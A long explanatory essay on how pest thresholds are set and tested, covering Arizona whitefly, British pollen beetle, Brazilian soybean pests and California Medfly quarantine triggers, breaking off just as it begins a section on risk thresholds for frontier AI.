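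Predators are the main control on whitefly in Arizona. Naranjo and Ellsworth followed 14 generations of immature whiteflies in unsprayed cotton, and about 4.4% survived to adulthood. Insecticides that act on nymphs reduced survival to less than 1%. That small difference separates an outbreak from good control, so a spray that lets a few more whiteflies escape their predators can do a lot of damage.

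In 2008 a graduate student working with the two entomologists tested this by spraying cotton plots four times, two weeks apart, with acephate, an insecticide that kills many predators but is poor at killing whiteflies. Whiteflies then multiplied until the plants lost their leaves early and died. In the unsprayed plots next to them, whitefly numbers stayed much lower and the plants grew normally.

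Arizona growers routinely used acephate against lygus bugs, and a single spray reduced the predators in a field for up to seven weeks. In 2006 and 2007, when whiteflies were otherwise at historic lows, plots treated with acephate for lygus still had whitefly outbreaks after the second spray. Entomologists call this a secondary pest outbreak, because spraying for one insect lets another multiply. They call it resurgence when the sprayed pest itself comes back in greater numbers, as the soybean aphid did in the Minnesota trial.

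Resistance takes longer to appear and is harder to reverse. From 1993 to 1995, Arizona growers relied on mixtures of pyrethroids with other insecticides. By 1995 the mixtures were failing. In *Monitoring and Management of Whitefly Resistance to Insecticides in Arizona*, Dennehy, Williams and colleagues (1996) confirmed more than 100-fold resistance to one of the main mixtures.

Whiteflies move between farms and crops, so a grower who sprays needlessly also promotes resistance to an insecticide that neighbours depend on. The 2004 Extension guide therefore sets limits for whole neighbourhoods. Where farms within two miles grow only cotton, growers should use neonicotinoids, another group of insecticides, no more than twice a season. Where those farms also grow melons and vegetables, growers should not use neonicotinoids on cotton at all.

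### Selective insecticides

Arizona growers were already counting whiteflies and using a threshold to time their sprays when the insects became resistant to the insecticides. Every spray, whether needed or not, also killed the whiteflies' predators and left growers more dependent on the next spray.

In 1996 regulators gave growers emergency permission to use two insect growth regulators, pyriproxyfen and buprofezin, which stop whiteflies developing and spare most of their predators. After a single well-timed spray, whitefly numbers typically rose briefly, then collapsed and stayed low, in some trials for up to twelve weeks, far longer than the chemical was active. Three to five weeks after spraying, plots treated with the growth regulators had more predators per whitefly than plots treated with older insecticides or left unsprayed.

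Growers sprayed against whitefly an average of 4.1 times a season from 1991 to 1995, 1.18 times over the next five years, and 0.60 times from 2006 to 2008. Naranjo and Ellsworth, who helped design the programme, estimate that it saved more than $200 million in control costs and lost yield over 14 years.

The fall in spraying can't all be due to the growth regulators, because other things changed around the same time. Growers began planting cotton genetically modified to resist caterpillars in 1996, and later switched to a more selective insecticide for lygus. Vegetable growers had already reduced the number of whiteflies in the area with a soil treatment. The experiments are better evidence that the growth regulators reduced spraying. In a commercial-scale trial in 1996, fields that started with growth regulators needed fewer sprays for similar control than fields on the usual rotation, and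 generally kept more natural enemies.

### Thresholds against routine spraying

The Arizona record covers growers who changed insecticides, but it doesn't show what would have happened if they had ignored counts altogether. *IPM reduces insecticide applications by 95% while maintaining or enhancing crop yields* (Pecenka, Ingwell and colleagues, 2021) compared routine insecticide use with treatment based on need on five research farms in Indiana. On each farm, the researchers chose two fields several kilometres apart and randomly assigned one to each approach. They grew corn in both fields from 2017 to 2020, with a small plot of watermelon in the middle of each from 2018.

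In the routine fields, the corn was grown from insecticide-coated seed, and the watermelons received an insecticide drench at planting and four sprays on fixed dates. In the threshold fields, the corn was grown from uncoated seed, and the watermelons were sprayed only when a weekly count reached five striped cucumber beetles per plant. Over three seasons on the five farms, the routine watermelons received 77 insecticide treatments and the threshold watermelons received four.

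The threshold plots yielded 25.7% more watermelon by weight. Pollinators visited more than twice as many flowers per minute there, and wild bees rather than honeybees accounted for the difference. Beetles spoiled 55 melons in the threshold plots and one in the routine plots, but this was less than 5% of the potential yield. Insecticides for watermelon cost about $3 a hectare under the threshold and $101 under the routine programme. The extra fruit was worth about $4,500 a hectare, far more than the money saved on insecticides.

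Corn yields did not differ significantly, but the corn half of the experiment tested the removal of a seed treatment, not a threshold, because seed must be coated before anyone can count the pests. Because the corn and watermelon treatments always changed together, the team could not tell how much each contributed to the loss of bees.

Watermelon is also an unusually favourable crop for this approach, as Pecenka and colleagues acknowledge. It depends on bees and tolerates many beetles, and the beetles seldom reached the threshold. *Comparing Prophylactic Versus Threshold-Based Insecticide Programs for Striped Cucumber Beetle* reports the same pattern on commercial farms, where fields treated anywhere from one to ten times a season had similar numbers of beetles, consistently below five per plant. Even fields that growers never treated stayed below that number, so most of the sprays aimed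 at this beetle were, in effect, unnecessary.

The threshold leaves less room for error when beetles are numerous. *Insecticides outweigh rye cover crop in triggering secondary pest outbreaks* describes a later watermelon trial in which the threshold plots produced fewer and smaller melons than the routine plots in 2023, but similar yields in 2024. In 2023, beetles twice reached almost 11 per plant, and the researchers suspect that they sprayed too late on one of those occasions. They suggest spraying at two beetles instead of five.

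The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis covering 34 crops, cited in *The functional role of ants in no‐till cropping systems*. Compared with calendar spraying, using thresholds left more beneficial insects and their relatives and reduced insecticide use by 44%, less than half the reduction in Indiana.

Some pests need stricter control. The Asian citrus psyllid spreads huanglongbing, an incurable disease of citrus trees. *Economic injury levels for Asian citrus psyllid control in process oranges* compared monthly spraying with two thresholds in commercial groves. At one site, monthly spraying gave the highest yield in all four seasons, although the advantage was not always statistically clear. In the last season, it yielded about 13% more than spraying at the stricter threshold. Monthly spraying also costs more, so the higher yield may not have meant higher profit. But where a few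 insects can do lasting harm, some needless spraying may be worth the expense.

### Adjusting the threshold for predators

A fixed threshold treats two fields with five whiteflies per leaf alike, even if one is full of predators and the other has none. A dynamic threshold rises when natural enemies are abundant. Suppose serious damage begins at ten adults per leaf and a spray takes a week to arrange and work. If whiteflies are doubling every week, the grower has to act at five. If predators have slowed whitefly growth to 25% a week, the grower can wait until eight. If predators are holding numbers steady below ten, the grower need not spray at all.

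A 1994 trial in Arizona suggested that waiting longer to spray could be worthwhile even with the older insecticides. Raising the threshold from five to ten adults per leaf let whitefly numbers rise slightly and preserved somewhat more predators. Thresholds above ten did not prevent economic loss.

In *Development of Biological Control Informed Thresholds for Management of Whitefly in Cotton*, Naranjo, Vandervoet and Ellsworth (2020) identified six predators that suppress whitefly in Arizona and estimated the predator-to-whitefly ratios at which natural control is working. A grower uses these ratios alongside the usual whitefly count. When whiteflies reach the threshold but there are enough predators, the grower can hold off spraying and check again.

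This is harder for the scout. Advice published by Farm Progress (2014) is for Arizona growers to do the 30-leaf whitefly count and then sweep the crop with a net to count natural enemies. The scout has to recognise several small, fast-moving species and sweep consistently. The ratio of predators to whiteflies also combines the errors of both counts. If the scout overestimates the predators by 20% and underestimates the whiteflies by 20%, the ratio comes out 50% too high, and the grower may not spray a field that needs it.

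Sterling and colleagues took far more into account with TEXCIM, their computer model for Texas cotton. It forecast the value of a spray from the state of the crop, the local weather, and counts of several pests, ten groups of predators and ten groups of parasites. They argued that only a model could weigh so many factors at once. But someone still had to collect the counts in each field, and Arizona's growers had preferred sampling a fixed 30 leaves to using a sequential plan that would often have let them stop sooner.

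## Retesting old thresholds for pollen beetle and soybean pests

Arizona's entomologists set their whitefly threshold during an outbreak and tested it in growers' fields within a few years. Few thresholds have had that much attention. British farmers have used some of theirs for decades, while the crops have changed a good deal.

### Thresholds of unknown origin

The Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB) is a public body that British farmers fund through a compulsory levy. In 2009 its cereals and oilseeds arm, then called HGCA, published *A review of invertebrate pest thresholds*, which examined how sound the country's thresholds were. The review counts 22 pest species that attack cereals and oilseed rape (canola), 16 of which had thresholds. The reviewers could not trace the origin of eight of these thresholds, and two of the other eight were more than thirty years old.

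A threshold's age matters because the yield lost to a given injury depends on the crop as well as the insect, and crop varieties change. Leather and Atanasova (2017), in *Without up to date pest thresholds sustainable agriculture is nothing but a pipe-dream*, trace the British threshold for the grain aphid to 1979, when cereal varieties were about 50% taller than modern ones. Modern varieties also divide their resources between grain and straw very differently. Leather and Atanasova can't say whether the right threshold is now higher or lower. Yield is limited by the supply of sugars in wheat and by how much the grains can store in barley, so the same aphids may do different harm in each.

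Sowing practices and the climate have also changed, and these changes can shift thresholds in opposite directions. Warmer weather lets autumn-sown crops grow more over winter, which may help them tolerate pests. But farmers now sow wheat more thinly, which leaves fewer shoots to spare when a pest kills some. *Thresholds and prediction models to support the sustainable management of herbivorous insects* (Leybourne, Storer and Marshall, 2024) reports a theoretical check suggesting that wheat can tolerate more damage from gout fly, which kills shoots, than the current threshold implies.

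The reviewers also found that farmers knew about thresholds and thought them important, but often ignored them when spraying. In most years, the whole British area of oilseed rape received at least one insecticide spray for which farmers gave no specific reason. The reviewers suggested that farmers had little confidence in the thresholds, that counting took too long and that insecticides were cheap.

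### Counting spare buds

The pollen beetle became the main test of whether better evidence would help. The beetle, about 2.5 millimetres long, flies into oilseed rape in spring and bites into the flower buds to eat pollen and lay eggs. A damaged bud may wither without forming a pod. Once the flowers open, the beetle can reach the pollen without harming them, so the crop is at risk only before flowering.

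Growers used to spray a winter crop when it had 15 beetles per plant. Farmers Weekly's *New pollen beetle threshold challenges old wisdom* lists lower thresholds for crops that advisers thought more vulnerable: five for a slow-growing crop, three for a spring crop and two for a hybrid. HGCA's reviewers could not find the data behind this guidance.

HGCA then spent £112,386 on a project to replace it, which ran from April 2008 to March 2011 (AHDB, *Re-evaluating thresholds for pollen beetle in oilseed rape*). Steve Ellis and Pete Berry of ADAS, an agricultural consultancy, led the work. They started from the observation that oilseed rape produces many more flowers than it needs, so a plant can lose some to beetles and still yield as much.

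Ellis, Berry and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of an integrated pest management (IPM) strategy for pollen beetle*, explain how the calculation works. The researchers confined between 0 and 50 beetles on potted plants and found that one beetle could destroy nine buds. In field plots of spring and winter varieties, they counted the flowers and later the pods at harvest, and treated the difference as surplus. The threshold is then

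beetles tolerated per plant = surplus flowers per plant / 9

Farmers can't count surplus flowers in time, because a crop that has finished flowering is no longer at risk. But the surplus per plant depends on how closely the plants stand, since plants with more room grow more branches and so more flowers. Farmers can count plants months before the beetles arrive, and HGCA used that count to set the scale it published in 2013.

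The first two columns below give the values from AHDB's *The management of pollen beetle in oilseed rape*. The other columns are calculated from these values, assuming densities of 25, 40, 60 and 80 plants per square metre.

| Plants per square metre | Threshold (beetles per plant) | Spare buds implied, per plant | Beetles per square metre at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 30 | 25 | 225 | 625 |
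| 30–50 | 18 | 162 | 720 |
| 50–70 | 11 | 99 | 660 |
| More than 70 | 7 | 63 | 560 |

The threshold per plant falls by more than two-thirds from the top of the scale to the bottom, but the number of beetles per square metre hardly changes. A square metre of oilseed rape can tolerate roughly 600 or 700 beetles however many plants are growing on it. The scale mostly converts that number into a count per plant, which a scout can measure.

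A single threshold of 15 beetles per plant gives the wrong result for both thin and dense crops. Suppose two winter crops each have 600 beetles per square metre. The thin crop, with 25 plants per square metre, has 24 beetles per plant, which is enough to justify spraying under the old rule but not under the new scale. The dense crop, with 80 plants per square metre, has only 7.5 beetles per plant, which is enough under the new scale but not under the old rule.

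The threshold changed most for hybrids. It had been two because growers sow hybrids thinly, and advisers thought this made them more vulnerable. It is now 25 for a hybrid crop with fewer than 30 plants per square metre. Spring crops turned out to have at least as many surplus flowers as winter crops, so both now share the same scale, although AHDB still considers spring crops more exposed because their buds are often at the vulnerable stage when the beetles arrive.

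### What the scale leaves out

This calculation excludes the price of the crop and the cost of spraying, so the scale doesn't change with them as the calculated soybean aphid threshold does. It estimates the point at which beetles begin to reduce the yield. An economic injury level would be somewhat higher, because the first few lost pods aren't worth the price of a spray. The scale is also cautious because it uses the maximum number of buds that a beetle can destroy.

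Density is an imperfect guide to the surplus, however. Ellis and colleagues found large differences between seasons that they could not predict, and at least one variety, Castille, had relatively few surplus flowers. They report a range of 531 to 14,087 surplus flowers per plant. That unit can't be right if the threshold scale is correct, because 531 spare flowers would feed 59 beetles, more than twice the highest threshold. The figures may be per square metre. Whatever the unit, the largest surplus was about 26 times the smallest, while the highest threshold is less than four times the lowest.

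Using density also means the grower has to measure a second thing. AHDB advises counting plants at several places in the field once they have five or six leaves, and again in spring if many have died over winter. When the buds are green to yellow, the grower counts beetles on at least ten plants along a line of 30 metres or more from the edge of the field towards its centre. An error in the plant count can change the decision as easily as an error in the beetle count. With 14 beetles per plant, a grower who estimates 45 plants per square metre should wait, but one who estimates 55 should spray.

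Will Foss, an agronomist in Suffolk, told Farmers Weekly that the scale would take more time and "assumes even crops, which is rarely a reality". One end of a field may have a thick, early crop while pigeons have stripped the other. Ellis replied that the early plants would flower first and draw beetles away from the rest. Foss also warned that beetles are usually most numerous near the edge, so a grower who doesn't walk far enough in will overestimate their numbers. Seimandi-Corda, Jenkins and Cook have since questioned how robust counts of adult beetles are in general, in *Sampling pollen beetle (Brassicogethes aeneus) pressure in oilseed rape* (2021).

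A forecast can at least reduce the work of checking fields. Ellis and colleagues tested a free online tool from the pesticide company Bayer that uses local weather to predict when beetles will fly. In five fields, checking when the tool advised it took an average of 3.6 visits a season, compared with 5.6 for weekly checks. The researchers had lowered the thresholds so that there would be something to detect. Checks prompted by the tool caught 83% of the occasions when beetles exceeded them, compared with 52% for weekly checks.

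### Trials without enough beetles

AHDB spent another £120,000 on that project, which began in August 2013 and was meant to test the new scale in the field. The team compared insecticides with no treatment at seven sites. The thresholds ranged from 11 to 25 beetles per plant, depending on plant density, but the highest count at any site was 4.8.

Spraying usually killed beetles but didn't raise yields. The exception was Terrington in 2016, where two insecticides raised yields without significantly reducing beetle numbers, so they may have worked by controlling other pests. Ellis and colleagues conclude that the experiments validate the scale. The experiments are good evidence against spraying at five beetles per plant, which many farmers were doing. But they can't show whether 18 is a better threshold than 15 or 10, because none of the crops had anywhere near that many beetles.

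In one of the five fields used to test the forecasting tool, sprayed plots yielded significantly more than unsprayed plots (5.34 versus 5.05 tonnes a hectare), which fits less well with the team's summary that insecticides did not significantly increase yield. Bud damage there did not differ significantly between the treatments, so beetles may not have been the reason. The difference remains unexplained, and about 0.3 tonnes a hectare would matter to a grower.

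The researchers had so few beetles that they also imitated beetle damage by cutting off buds. Removing every bud from the main flowering stem had no clear effect on yield. At one site, this removed an average of 74 buds per plant, which would take at least eight beetles to destroy. The result supports the idea that the plant produces more buds than it needs, although the experiment tested only the lower part of the scale.

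Growers had worried that crops damaged by pigeons would cope less well with pollen beetles, so the team mowed some plots to imitate grazing. Mowing significantly reduced yield in two of four experiments, by 0.54 tonnes a hectare in the worse case, after a dry spring. But mown plants tolerated the loss of buds as well as unmown ones. AHDB still advises that backward and pigeon-damaged crops are at greater risk from the beetle.

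### Why British spraying fell

Before the revision, farmers sprayed far more often than even the old threshold justified. Government surveys between 2004 and 2014 found more than 15 beetles per plant at only 16 of 462 sites, or 3.5%. In 2004, 36% of the insecticide applied to oilseed rape was for pollen beetle.

The share of the crop area sprayed for pollen beetle then fell from 54% in 2012 to 40% in 2014, 22% in 2016 and 15% in 2018. Orson (2021), in *Thresholds to behold*, takes these figures from the national pesticide use survey and sees them as evidence that farmers were adopting thresholds. Farmers gave a reason for only 51% of sprays, so he had to assume that the rest followed the same pattern. Spraying dates, which the survey always records, confirm the trend.

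The new scale's contribution is harder to judge. Pyrethroid resistance in the beetle, which researchers first detected in Britain in 2006, gave farmers another reason to spray less. Spraying for two pod pests, a midge and a weevil, fell almost as steeply, from 44% of the area to 15%, although no resistance had been recorded in either. Orson himself mostly credits a simpler message, that the beetles do no harm once the flowers are open. The average number of insecticide sprays per crop fell only from 2.31 to 1.97, because farmers sprayed more in autumn against a different beetle after losing the seed treatments that had controlled it.

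### Old soybean thresholds in Brazil

Brazilian soybean growers began using thresholds between the late 1960s and the early 1970s, and insecticide use on the crop fell by about half nationally. *The Role of Economic Thresholds to Optimize Insecticide Application in Soybean Production* (2026) describes the conventional thresholds as still well established, although growers question whether they suit modern, high-yielding crops.

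Researchers have tested those doubts. In 2012 Batistela and colleagues re-evaluated the thresholds for leaf-eating pests in short-season soybeans using artificial defoliation, which meant removing leaf tissue themselves instead of waiting for insects to eat it. In 2015 Bueno and colleagues assessed a more conservative threshold for stink bugs, which pierce the pods and feed on the seeds. The 2026 review cites both studies and proposes raising thresholds where natural enemies are abundant, rather than recommending earlier spraying.

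The review also compares growers who used thresholds with those who did not, over twelve seasons. Growers using thresholds applied 54.1% less insecticide on average, and the gap was widest, at 70.6%, in 2024/25. They spent 53.7% less on pest control and harvested 2.9% more. An earlier comparison on five farms found that insecticide use was 39.7% lower on average.

Growers who choose to follow thresholds may be better managers in other ways, so the small yield advantage isn't strong evidence that thresholds raise yields. But if the old thresholds were so out of date that growers who followed them sprayed too late, their yields should have suffered, and there is no sign of that. The comparison can't show whether a somewhat higher or lower threshold would do better.

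Soybean thresholds also vary slightly between countries and between regions within them, for reasons that include the varieties grown, the mix of pests, the local climate, and the cost and effectiveness of the available treatments. This adjustment is coarser than the British one for plant density, because two neighbouring soybean growers use the same regional threshold even if one has a much stronger crop.

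Many Brazilian growers spray before pests reach the threshold, or on a fixed schedule. They consider counting pests slow and complicated, with little certain profit. Adding insecticide is convenient when they are already spraying a herbicide or fungicide. Growers may also face several pests at once, each below its own threshold. Researchers can combine caterpillars of different species by converting their sizes into the amount of leaf they eat. They can't easily add stink bugs to the total, because stink bugs damage seeds, which affects the plant differently from losing leaves.

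### How unsupported numbers last

Leather and Atanasova report that in 2014 the official page on cereal and corn insects from the agriculture department in Alberta, Canada, acknowledged that many of its thresholds were nominal, with no research to support them. Others were based on research that was decades old and in some cases not Canadian, such as a 1980 study of aphids on spring wheat in South Dakota.

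Nobody knows how inaccurate the existing thresholds are, but a farmer reading that page still has to decide whether to spray and may have no better guidance. Leather and Atanasova describe the choice as between relying on personal experience, perhaps with varieties no longer in use, and using an old threshold that may now be too high or too low.

An unsupported threshold can also last because it is rarely tested. If only 3.5% of fields ever exceed 15 beetles per plant, few growers will see what happens when they wait until that point. Growers who spray at five beetles per plant won't learn what happens at 15 unless they leave part of the field unsprayed for comparison. HGCA discovered that the pollen beetle threshold had no traceable basis only when it paid someone to look for one.

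Replacing such numbers is expensive. The two pollen beetle projects together cost about £232,000, although the second also covered traps, forecasting and another pest. Leather and Atanasova count six major arable crops in Britain, each with at least six important insect pests, for a total of at least 36 thresholds. At the same cost per pest, revising them all would cost more than £8 million, and new crop varieties would keep making the results out of date. Leather and Atanasova report that research councils and other funders appear unwilling to pay.

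### Who sets the numbers, and whether farmers must follow them

In Britain, AHDB decides which thresholds to revise and publishes the results. Consultants at ADAS and scientists at Rothamsted Research, an agricultural institute, did the pollen beetle work. Farmers pay for the research through the levy, and they save money when it shows that a spray is unnecessary. In Alberta, the provincial government issues the thresholds. In the American soybean states, university extension services issue the advice, so entomologists at ten universities could jointly defend the figure of 250 aphids. In Brazil, Embrapa, the federal agricultural research corporation, has led much of the retesting.

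These bodies get their authority from farmers' trust and cannot make anyone wait to spray. The AHDB project report even disclaims liability for any loss from relying on it. The evidence behind a threshold therefore matters more, and Ellis told Farmers Weekly that he hoped growers would take more notice "now we can show how these thresholds were developed". The Brazilian review calls for public policies that encourage the use of thresholds, and in 2021 the British government was consulting on a pesticide plan that might include them. Orson supported thresholds for insects but warned against using a "penal pesticide reduction target" to force faster change. A British grower who sprays at three beetles per plant is only ignoring advice, while fruit fly quarantines in California are legally binding on the orchards inside them.

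## Quarantine triggers for fruit flies in California

The Mediterranean fruit fly, or Medfly, lays its eggs in more than 250 kinds of fruit and vegetables. The larvae tunnel through the flesh and make it unfit to eat. In August 2025 the California Department of Food and Agriculture (CDFA) confirmed two adult Medflies in traps in San Jose. Two flies do no measurable damage, but within eight days 109 square miles were under quarantine. CDFA's *Proclamation of Emergency Program for the Mediterranean Fruit Fly* (2025) sets out the reasons and the treatment plan.

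### Why the threshold is close to zero

A soybean grower who sprays too late for aphids loses part of one crop. If the Medfly becomes established in California, growers will face it every year, and other states and countries may restrict their fruit. According to CDFA, the crops at risk are worth $17.93 billion a year.

Break-even thresholds count only one season's damage, so here it is more useful to compare the cost of eradication with the loss from establishment multiplied by the amount eradication reduces the chance of establishment. A 1995 estimate put the direct cost of an established Medfly at $493 million to $875 million a year. Suppose an eradication programme costs $20 million. Even at the lower estimate, and counting only one year of losses, the programme pays for itself if it cuts the chance of establishment by about four percentage points.

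Waiting also makes eradication harder. CDFA's main method is to release sterile male flies, which mate with wild females so that they lay infertile eggs. This works best with about 100 sterile flies for every wild one, so a wild population ten times as large needs ten times as many sterile flies. Predators and parasites can't eliminate the remaining flies, because they become less effective as their prey becomes scarce. Arizona cotton growers could tolerate the few whiteflies that predators missed, but a few surviving Medflies can restart the infestation.

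### From one fly to a quarantine

The federal triggers are in APHIS's *Cooperative Fruit Fly Emergency Response Triggers & Guidelines* (2020), from the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, part of the US Department of Agriculture. The state's quarantine rule, CDFA's *Section 3406. Mediterranean Fruit Fly Interior Quarantine* (2025), uses the same numbers:

| Medfly find | Response |
|---|---|
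| One male or unmated female | Denser trapping for three life cycles |
| Two such adults within three miles and one life cycle | Eradication and quarantine |
| One mated female, egg, larva or pupa | Eradication and quarantine |

These triggers depend on evidence of breeding rather than on damage. A single male may have arrived in a traveller's fruit and will leave no offspring if he finds no mate. If no more flies turn up for three generations, officials presume that he was a stray. One mated female is enough to trigger a quarantine because she can start a population alone. But where the state already releases sterile flies, as it does around Los Angeles, a mated female has probably mated with a sterile male, so she counts as one ordinary adult under the state rule.

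After the first fly, CDFA adds traps across a square nine miles on each side, centred on the find. The central square mile gets 125 traps within 24 hours, and each of the eight square miles around it gets 50. The next three rings outward get 25, 20 and 10 traps per square mile. All of the roughly 1,725 traps are in place within 72 hours. Staff check the central traps daily for the first week.

Finding a second fly starts the eradication programme. In San Jose, the plan was for aircraft to release 250,000 sterile flies per square mile each week within 3.5 miles of each find, or nearly ten million a week around a single site. Crews would spray trees within 200 metres of each find with an insecticide bait every one to two weeks. If a property had larvae, a mated female or several adults, crews would also strip all host fruit within at least 100 metres.

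The quarantine extends at least 4.5 miles from the finds. CDFA starts from studies showing that Medflies travel up to 1.5 miles where there is fruit to lay eggs in, and triples that distance to allow for wind and people carrying fruit. The tripling is a judgement, although CDFA points to decades of successful use. The boundary must also go around commercial orchards rather than through them.

The length of a life cycle depends on the temperature. CDFA adds up the degrees by which the temperature exceeds 54.3°F, and a generation is complete when the total reaches 622 degree-days. A generation takes 40 days at a constant 70°F, when each day adds 15.7 degree-days, and 109 days at a constant 60°F. Three generations would end on 17 April 2026, about eight months after the San Jose finds.

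APHIS waits for more flies before imposing a quarantine for some other species. Finding two Oriental fruit flies triggers eradication, but a quarantine requires six flies if any was found within 4.5 miles of commercial host crops, and eight if none was. The quarantine trigger for the Mexican fruit fly is five flies.

### What the traps miss

Two trapped flies usually mean that there are many more. Fruit fly traps in California's cities are about 725 metres apart (Kean, Manoukis and Dominiak, 2023, *Review of surveillance systems for tephritid fruit fly threats*), and CDFA says the available Medfly lures attract flies from only a few yards away.

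Researchers have measured trap sensitivity by releasing flies and counting how many they recapture. *An agent-based simulation of extirpation of Ceratitis capitata* (Manoukis and Hoffman, 2013) reviews the results for male-lure traps at the standard density of five per square mile. One study implied that the traps catch about 2.2% of males during their adult lives, and another about 0.6%. If s is the chance of catching any one male, the chance of missing all n males is (1 − s)ⁿ.

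| Males present | Chance of missing them all, if traps catch 0.6% | If traps catch 2.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 80% |
| 100 | 55% | 11% |
| 500 | 5% | less than 0.1% |

This assumes that each male has the same independent chance of being caught. Real flies gather around fruit trees, so a cluster between traps may go undetected more often than the table shows.

California also uses food-baited traps, which catch both sexes. To account for these traps, Manoukis and Hoffman assumed an overall sensitivity of 2% to 3%, so two trapped flies would imply 66 to 100 adult females. Adults make up only about 2.4% of a growing population, and most of the rest are eggs and larvae inside fruit, so there would be roughly 2,800 to 4,200 females of all ages. The population may therefore already be in the thousands when the trap count reaches the trigger, even though the trigger is close to zero.

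New Zealand, which has no economically important fruit flies, accepts similar gaps in detection. Kean and colleagues report an estimated 59% chance that its national trapping programme would detect at least one of the first 100 Medfly males. By 10,000 males, the chance that traps or the public would detect the flies is above 99%.

### Are the flies already established?

Officials described the 2025 San Jose infestation as separate from one they had recently eradicated in neighbouring Alameda County, according to Growing Produce's *New Quarantine Established for Invasive Fruit Fly in Central California*. James Carey, an entomologist at the University of California, Davis, has argued since about 1990 that many such finds come from resident populations too small for the traps to detect reliably. He told a public hearing that eradication efforts were futile, according to UC ANR, the university's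 agriculture division.

In *From trickle to flood*, Papadopoulos, Plant and Carey (2013) extended the argument to other fruit flies and concluded that between five and nine species, including the Medfly, were established in California. They divided the affected regions into squares 14 kilometres across and estimated that, after a Medfly find in the Los Angeles area, the chance of another in the same square was 32% within one year and 64% within ten. They also noted that inspectors intercept fruit flies at airports across the southern United States and Europe, yet most southern states had never trapped any. If travellers were bringing in most of California's flies, the other states should have found more.

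The team then tested whether finds recurred in the same squares more often than random introductions would explain. For the Medfly in Los Angeles, random placement produced at least as much recurrence as observed less than 1% of the time. But as Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge, the test treats every square as equally suitable for flies and equally well trapped. A warm neighbourhood with many fruit trees and many traps would produce repeat finds even if every fly were a new arrival.

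In *Comments on the concept of ultra-low, cryptic tropical fruit fly populations*, Gutierrez, Ponti and Gilioli (2014) replied that recurrence could come from either a resident population or repeated introductions. In their climate model, the Medfly could live in coastal southern California but was unlikely to establish around San Francisco Bay. They also asked why the Medfly, if established, had not become abundant in 35 years, when the olive fly had spread widely. California's response to the two flies weakens that comparison, because the state tried to eradicate the Medfly wherever it appeared but never tried to eradicate the olive fly.

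Genetic evidence has not settled the matter. Both sides cite a 2002 study by Meixner and colleagues, whose title reports evidence for "multiple introductions and persistent populations".

The long gaps between finds are the harder problem for Carey's side. Papadopoulos and colleagues point to places where a species reappeared after 10 to 30 years with no catches. Ten years is at least thirty Medfly generations. Even if traps catch only 0.6% of males, a population that stayed at 100 males would almost certainly have at least one caught in that time. A population of ten males would have about a 16% chance of escaping detection, but a population that small could easily die out by chance. Populations that stayed hidden this long would have to be tiny or live where there are few traps. Papadopoulos and colleagues think they are tiny, and that officials grossly overestimate how well traps detect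 them.

The argument continued in *American Entomologist*, where two papers opposed Carey's view: *Can Polyphagous Invasive Tephritid Pest Populations Escape Detection for Years* (McInnis, Hendrichs and colleagues, 2017) and *To Repeat* (Shelly, Lance and colleagues, 2017). Kean and colleagues report that most researchers and authorities now attribute the finds to frequent introductions of flies, which trapping and treatment prevent from forming lasting populations.

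If Carey is right, a two-fly trigger is often met too late to prevent establishment. The trigger may still be worth keeping, because Papadopoulos and colleagues agree that the treatments have reduced fly numbers enough to keep export markets open. The state would then be suppressing the flies and would have to pay for that indefinitely.

### Malathion and stripped fruit trees

Most quarantines begin in cities, so city residents bear much of the disruption of protecting farms elsewhere. After traps caught Medflies in Santa Clara County in June 1980, many residents opposed aerial spraying with malathion, an insecticide. Governor Jerry Brown relied on ground spraying, fruit removal and sterile flies instead, but the infestation spread. In July 1981 the federal government threatened to quarantine produce from the whole state, and Brown ordered helicopters to spray malathion bait over homes. To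 show that malathion was safe, the head of the California Conservation Corps drank a glass of it, diluted. The state declared the fly eradicated in September 1982, after spending about $100 million.

Aerial spraying returned in later outbreaks. E. Leon Spaugy, Los Angeles County's agricultural commissioner from 1988 to 1998, oversaw the spraying of more than half the Los Angeles Basin. He told the Los Angeles Times (2013) that the scientists advising the programme "were never in agreement on much of anything" except that the Medfly was very harmful.

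California has not sprayed bait from the air since the 1994–95 campaign. CDFA says sterile flies, ground spraying and fruit removal together made this unnecessary. Public anger also affected trapping. Kean and colleagues report that after an aerial spraying incident, California stopped using malathion inside fruit fly traps. It switched to dibrom, which is probably more toxic to mammals.

The largest outbreak came in 2023, when officials recorded 957 invasive fruit flies of several species, up from 109 in 2022 and 60 in 2021, according to Agri-Pulse's *Invasive fruit flies keep testing California's defenses*. The Conservation Corps helped with trapping and fruit removal. In early 2024, crews stripped fruit from about 2,000 homes in Redlands, east of Los Angeles, to stop the Oriental fruit fly. CDFA concedes that fruit removal is intrusive and that residents may object to losing fruit they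 have grown.

In its answers to growers, CDFA (2023) also acknowledged the burden on farms of all sizes, but argued that acting immediately cost far less than living with established flies. Officials declared the outbreak over in 2024, but new quarantines soon followed. In January 2025, USDA (2025) released $129.2 million in emergency funds for fruit fly work in the United States and in buffer zones in Guatemala and Mexico.

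### Who declares a quarantine, and when it ends

A federal working group can reassess the APHIS triggers, while California writes its own triggers into state regulations. When finds meet the state trigger, CDFA defines the infested area and notifies the county agricultural commissioner, who requests the quarantine. APHIS restricts the movement of fruit to other states and publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*.

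Inside the boundary, growers need a permit to move unprocessed fruit, and the permit carries conditions to prevent infestation. Residents also need a permit to take backyard fruit off their property. Anyone affected can appeal within ten working days, but the appeal goes to CDFA itself and requires "clear and convincing evidence". The quarantine stays in force until CDFA decides.

The quarantine ends when three life cycles pass without another detection. In June 2025 APHIS and CDFA lifted an Oriental fruit fly quarantine around Garden Grove, south-east of Los Angeles, on this basis (APHIS, 2025). It had covered 88 square miles for seven months, although only 4.5 acres of that was commercial farmland.

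Quarantines end by convention after three generations without a catch, and Manoukis and Hoffman tested whether that is the right length. They simulated seven Medfly outbreaks in southern California between 2008 and 2010, running each 10,000 times, and recorded how long the flies took to die out in 95% of runs. In Escondido this took 167 days, but the actual quarantine lasted 337. A cold snap had killed many of the simulated flies, while the official calculation treated the cold as slowing their development, which extended the quarantine. In Imperial Beach it took 172 days, but the quarantine ended after 145. The model assumes that eradication works, so it can't show whether a hidden population survived.

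## Deriving an AI threshold from a tolerable level of harm

California reacts to two Medflies because an established population would cost growers so much. AI developers also want to act before a large harm occurs, but few have said how much risk of such harm they would accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that developers first state the level of risk they would accept, then use it to work out which capabilities call for safeguards.

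### Starting from the harm

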